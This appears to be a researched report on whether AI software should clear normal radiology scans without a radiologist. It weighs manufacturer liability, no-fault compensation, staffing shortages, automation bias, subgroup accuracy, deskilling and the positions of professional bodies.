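The Canadian Association of Radiologists has suggested that liability should shift towards the manufacturer as software becomes more autonomous, if the clinician used it exactly as intended, according to *AI in Cardiac Imaging*. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye test IDx-DR, already assumes liability for injuries its system causes and carries malpractice insurance. This is sensible because the manufacturer knows the software best and can improve it. But a hospital would need to read the contract closely, because a promise that covers only use as instructed may not protect a hospital that has changed its scanner or threshold.

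Insurance protects patients if the manufacturer cannot pay, and insurers that charge more for riskier systems would reward manufacturers of safer ones. This risk is hard to price because a faulty update could lower the software's scores at every hospital that uses it, whereas one radiologist's mistakes affect only that radiologist's patients. The claims from a faulty update would also arrive together, years later.

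A no-fault scheme would compensate patients without requiring them to prove negligence or a defect. Denmark and Sweden already have such schemes for injuries in health care. The European Union's new directive lets countries use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, when no liable company exists or none can pay. A small charge on each scan that AI clears could fund a no-fault scheme.

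Such a scheme would have to define which misses qualify. In the Spanish AITIC trial, AI cleared about 0.55 known cancers per 1,000 examinations. If the scheme paid €100,000 for each, it would cost €55 per cleared scan, probably far more than the reading time saved is worth. If it paid only the women seriously harmed by the delay, and they were one in ten, the cost would be €5.50. A scheme could also limit payment to cancers that independent radiologists find when they read the original image mixed with others, without knowing the outcome. That would be fairer than asking whether a tumour is visible in hindsight.

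Hospitals could also tell patients when no radiologist has read their scan. Patients might then ask for a human reading, or return sooner if symptoms persist. Disclosure would also help the woman in the example sue, because she cannot claim against a manufacturer she does not know was involved. For this to work, the hospital would have to record the software version, threshold and score with each report. In the EU, telling patients would not free the manufacturer from liability, because the directive forbids manufacturers to exclude liability to an injured person by contract. But the manufacturer could argue that a clear warning about missed tumours lowered the level of safety patients were entitled to expect.

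## The case for and against removing the radiologist

In spring 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. TechSpot reported that Katz sees this as a way to cut costs and offer screening to more people. Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie. Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, urged management to "value healers over algorithms".

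Katz was talking about replacing radiologists on a large scale. Letting AI clear only the most obviously normal scans is a much smaller step, and some objections to Katz's idea apply less strongly to it.

### Shortages and delays

Many patients already wait too long for a radiologist's report. The UK needs another 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. This is a shortfall of 32%, which the college expects to reach 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans (mainly CT and MRI) grew by 5.9% a year, while the consultant workforce grew by 3.9%. In 2024/25, more than a million examinations missed the 28-day reporting target. Of the doctors who lead radiology departments, 79% knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. The college campaigns for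 more radiologists, and the shortfall is its own estimate, but the number of late reports does not depend on that estimate.

These delays change what AI should be compared with. If a chest radiograph waits five weeks for a radiologist, the treating doctor has to treat the patient without a report. An AI report that arrives within minutes might be safer than waiting, even if the radiologist's report would have been more accurate.

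But clearing normal chest radiographs would do little to reduce the shortage of radiologists. Nearly half a million of the late examinations were complex scans, which neither ChestLink nor Vara's system can read. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting. Assuming chest radiographs take up a tenth of that time, clearing 20% of them with AI, as in the British silent trial, would free about 1% of consultants' time, or roughly 40 full-time posts. Even if the true share were three times as large, the saving would be small compared with the shortage of 2,313. AI can clear more than half of screening mammograms, but reading them takes up only about 9% of breast radiologists' time in Norway.

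Hospitals could instead use triage tools that only reorder the queue. Patients who are probably ill would then wait less, but the total workload would stay the same.

AI that assists radiologists has not saved much work either. Among UK departments that use it to help interpret images, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% that it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters that it had made no difference. Some of these tools were new, so benefits may still appear. One explanation, given by former RSNA president Curtis Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), is that radiologists have to check everything the software marks and work out which marks are false. This strengthens the case for letting AI report some scans without a radiologist.

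Clearing the easy scans might also let radiologists concentrate more on the hard ones. The prevalence experiments described earlier offer some support for this, but a day with only difficult scans may be more tiring. UK hospitals already send many scans, often the simpler ones, to outside companies. The college suspects this has increased the mental load on hospital radiologists, who are left with a larger share of complex cases.

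### Whether a human check protects patients

A radiologist who almost always agrees with the AI adds little protection, and one who disagrees at the wrong times makes the results worse. The experiments described earlier found signs of both problems. Similar problems occurred with computer-aided detection, an older and simpler kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), it did well in early trials, Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms.

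In a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a different group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had not marked. Medicare ended the extra payment for using the software in 2018.

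This history shows that human oversight can fail, but it is also a reason not to rely on promising experiments. The software of that time was almost certainly too inaccurate to read mammograms alone, so removing the radiologists would have been worse than leaving them to misuse it.

The protection a human check gives depends on how the hospital organises it. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's result cannot simply defer to the AI. In AITIC, radiologists working without AI caught the 11 cancers that the AI had cleared, but this took almost 40,000 readings. Defenders of human reading therefore have to show that these readings are a better use of radiologists' time than reading overdue CT scans.

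### What radiologists notice

Radiologists can use the patient's history and earlier images, which many AI systems cannot. This advantage was modest in the chest X-ray experiment, where the clinical history reduced radiologists' errors by 4%. It may also shrink if AI systems become able to use the same information. In *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* (2026), the American College of Radiology describes a hypothetical AI system that would review a patient's earlier scans, notes and laboratory results together.

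Radiologists can also notice things that nobody asked about. According to Mousa, most radiology AI looks for a single finding in one type of image. This objection is weaker for the newest chest X-ray systems, which check for 85 or more findings, but any fixed list has gaps, as the missed mass in the Dutch study showed. The objection also matters less in mammography, which is mainly a search for cancer.

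A more serious concern is that AI may not recognise when an image or a patient is unlike those it was trained on. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, attributes human errors mostly to perception, fatigue and distraction, and AI errors mostly to unfamiliar cases and missing context. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because the staples left bright streaks on the image. Developers often leave dark, blurred or ambiguous images out of their training data. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital.

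According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers consider automated checks of image quality necessary before any programme leaves scans unread. These checks can reject poor images, but they don't detect unusual patients, so a sharp, well-positioned image of a rare disease would pass.

### Differences between patient groups

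AI may be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Mousa writes that medical image collections tend to contain fewer children, women and members of ethnic minorities, and that many do not record sex or race, which makes any difference in accuracy hard to measure.

An AI system's average performance can hide much worse results in a small group of patients. Suppose it clears 4% of the cancers among 95% of women, but 12% among the other 5%. If cancer is equally common in both groups, the system clears 4.4% overall, which is close to the 4% in the larger group. AITIC had 11 cleared cancers in total, far too few to detect such a difference. The American College of Radiology wants developers to test AI on separate patient groups before hospitals use it, and hospitals to keep comparing the groups afterwards.

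Access to radiologists is unequal too. The shortfall of radiologists is 43% in small British acute hospitals and 30% in teaching hospitals. Within Scotland, it ranges from 16% in the south-east to 50% in the north. An AI system that is slightly less accurate for some patients could still help them if they wait the longest. But if only understaffed hospitals left scans unread by a radiologist, their patients would receive a different standard of care from patients elsewhere.

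### Training and skills

Trainees learn what normal looks like by reading many normal scans, and AI would remove some of those scans from their work. Outsourcing has a similar effect. Of the heads of UK radiology departments, 55% are concerned that outsourcing limits training, although this figure reflects their opinions and doesn't measure what trainees have learned.

Hospitals could give trainees a sample of the cleared scans, mixed with other scans and without the AI's results. This would also help audit the AI. But senior radiologists would have to supervise the work, and the Royal College of Radiologists reports that they already have too little time for teaching.

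Qualified doctors might also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain the fall. In addition, these doctors had used AI as an aid, whereas radiologists would keep reading the scans left after AI cleared the easy ones. A loss of skill would matter most if the AI failed and radiologists had to read everything again.

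### Errors that affect a whole programme

A faulty software update could affect every patient in a screening programme. Suppose a programme screens 500,000 women a year, of whom 3,250 have cancer, and an update raises the share of cancers that the AI wrongly reports as normal from 4% to 10%. The AI would then miss 195 more cancers a year. One radiologist who read 10,000 of these mammograms a year and began to miss an extra 6% of cancers would miss about four more, and a second reader might catch some of them.

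Software errors are easier to correct, though. Once somebody discovers a fault, the screening programme can run all the stored images through a corrected version and call back the women affected. It can't do this for a tired radiologist's mistakes. The programme can also install updates at a few sites first, or use different products in different places. But somebody has to discover a fault before it can be corrected, and monitoring can take years to reveal a small rise in missed cancers.

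### What patients and professional bodies want

Most people seem to want a human involved. In a survey of 922 Dutch women that Ongena and colleagues published in 2021, 77.8% agreed that a person needs to check AI's reading of a screening mammogram. They were more divided on using AI as the second reader, with 37.6% in favour and 37.1% neutral. The survey preceded the large trials and asked about a general principle. Patients choosing between an AI result today and a radiologist's report in five weeks might answer differently.

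The professional bodies want radiologists to supervise AI, but they do not all say that a radiologist must look at every scan. In *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms* (2025), the American College of Radiology told the White House that autonomous AI should operate only under the oversight of qualified clinicians. In its 2026 letter, the College defined these clinicians as people who could do the same work without AI. This wording might allow a radiologist to supervise a system without reading each image.

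The American College of Radiology (ACR) used to be stricter. In 2020, it and the RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on developing approval routes for autonomous radiology AI, including AI that identifies normal scans (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). It has since concentrated on standards for hospitals. In 2026 it approved its first practice guidance for imaging AI, and in December it launched an accreditation programme that will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

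In a 2025 statement on the EU's AI Act, the European Society of Radiology called for human oversight that protects clinical decisions and prevents automation bias. The European Society of Breast Imaging is more open to reducing the human role. Schiaffino and colleagues write in its recommendations that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers if programmes closely monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found.

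The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that radiologists lead the use of AI and that hospitals avoid tools not proven to improve care. It would prefer more investment in AI for administrative work. The Australian and New Zealand college also wants its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

These bodies represent people whose work is at stake. In the same 2026 letter, for example, the American College of Radiology asks that Medicare recognise the time radiologists spend checking AI's output. Katz has an interest too, since hospitals pay radiologists' salaries, but neither interest shows that the arguments are wrong.

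### Intermediate options

Hospitals can reduce the radiologist's role without removing it completely.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist reads each scan instead of two | Saves up to half of the readings | Saves nothing where one person already reads each scan |
| AI issues normal reports at once, and a radiologist reads every cleared scan later | Patients get results sooner | Saves no reading time, and some patients have to be called back |
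| AI issues normal reports at once, and a radiologist reads a sample later | Saves most of the reading time for cleared scans | Finds few errors when disease is rare |
| AI clears scans only where no radiologist is available | Helps patients who wait the longest | Understaffed hospitals may be least able to monitor the AI |

Moving from two readers to one has the best evidence, including a randomised trial, and is the most cautious choice for European breast screening.

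Delayed reading is better suited to chest radiographs, which usually have only one reader. If the AI missed a tumour, a radiologist might find it two weeks later instead of after a year of worsening symptoms. The radiologist would need to read the cleared scans mixed with others, because anyone who knew the AI had called them all normal might only glance at them. The hospital would also need a reliable way to reach patients whose results changed.

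The case for using AI alone is strongest where the alternative is no report or a very late one, but somebody still has to act on the result. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologist Fergus Gleeson warned at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology of harm if non-radiologists used AI without national training, examinations or audits.

A temporary measure could also become permanent. In 2025, 38% of UK radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, and a hospital that could issue reports without radiologists would have less reason to resume hiring them. One safeguard would be to let AI clear only scans that have already missed the reporting target.

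### Demand for radiologists since 2016

Demand for radiologists has grown since Hinton's remark. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, more than 48% above its 2015 level. In the UK, about 11 doctors applied for each training place in 2025, up from four in 2013, and the number of consultants grew by 4.3% in a year.

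Retirements and departures add to the demand. The share of American radiologists who left their jobs or the profession each year rose from 5.3% in 2013 to 8.5% in 2022, and about 19% of European radiologists are due to retire within five years, according to Healthcare in Europe.

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the growth in the number of American radiologists to AI making them more effective and therefore more in demand. The British census gives this little support, since most departments found that AI had not reduced their work. The growing number of scans is a simpler explanation.

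Greater efficiency could still increase demand, as it may have done before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results arrived sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa expects something similar if AI makes reading cheaper. But this history is a weak guide to what would happen if AI worked alone, because a radiologist still had to read each digital image. Mousa also names regulation and insurance among the reasons AI has not replaced radiologists, and both could change.

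Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, oversee examinations, discuss patients at team meetings, teach, and perform procedures such as biopsies. A 2012 study found that radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. British consultants now spend 48% of their time on reporting. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded a company that sells reporting software, told Imaging Technology News that reporting takes 75–80% of the day.

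The differences are partly due to how radiologists work. Those who read scans remotely see few patients and have less contact with other doctors, so AI that reported scans alone would replace more of their work. In the UK, 654 consultants now work mainly for remote reading companies, more than twice as many as five years ago.
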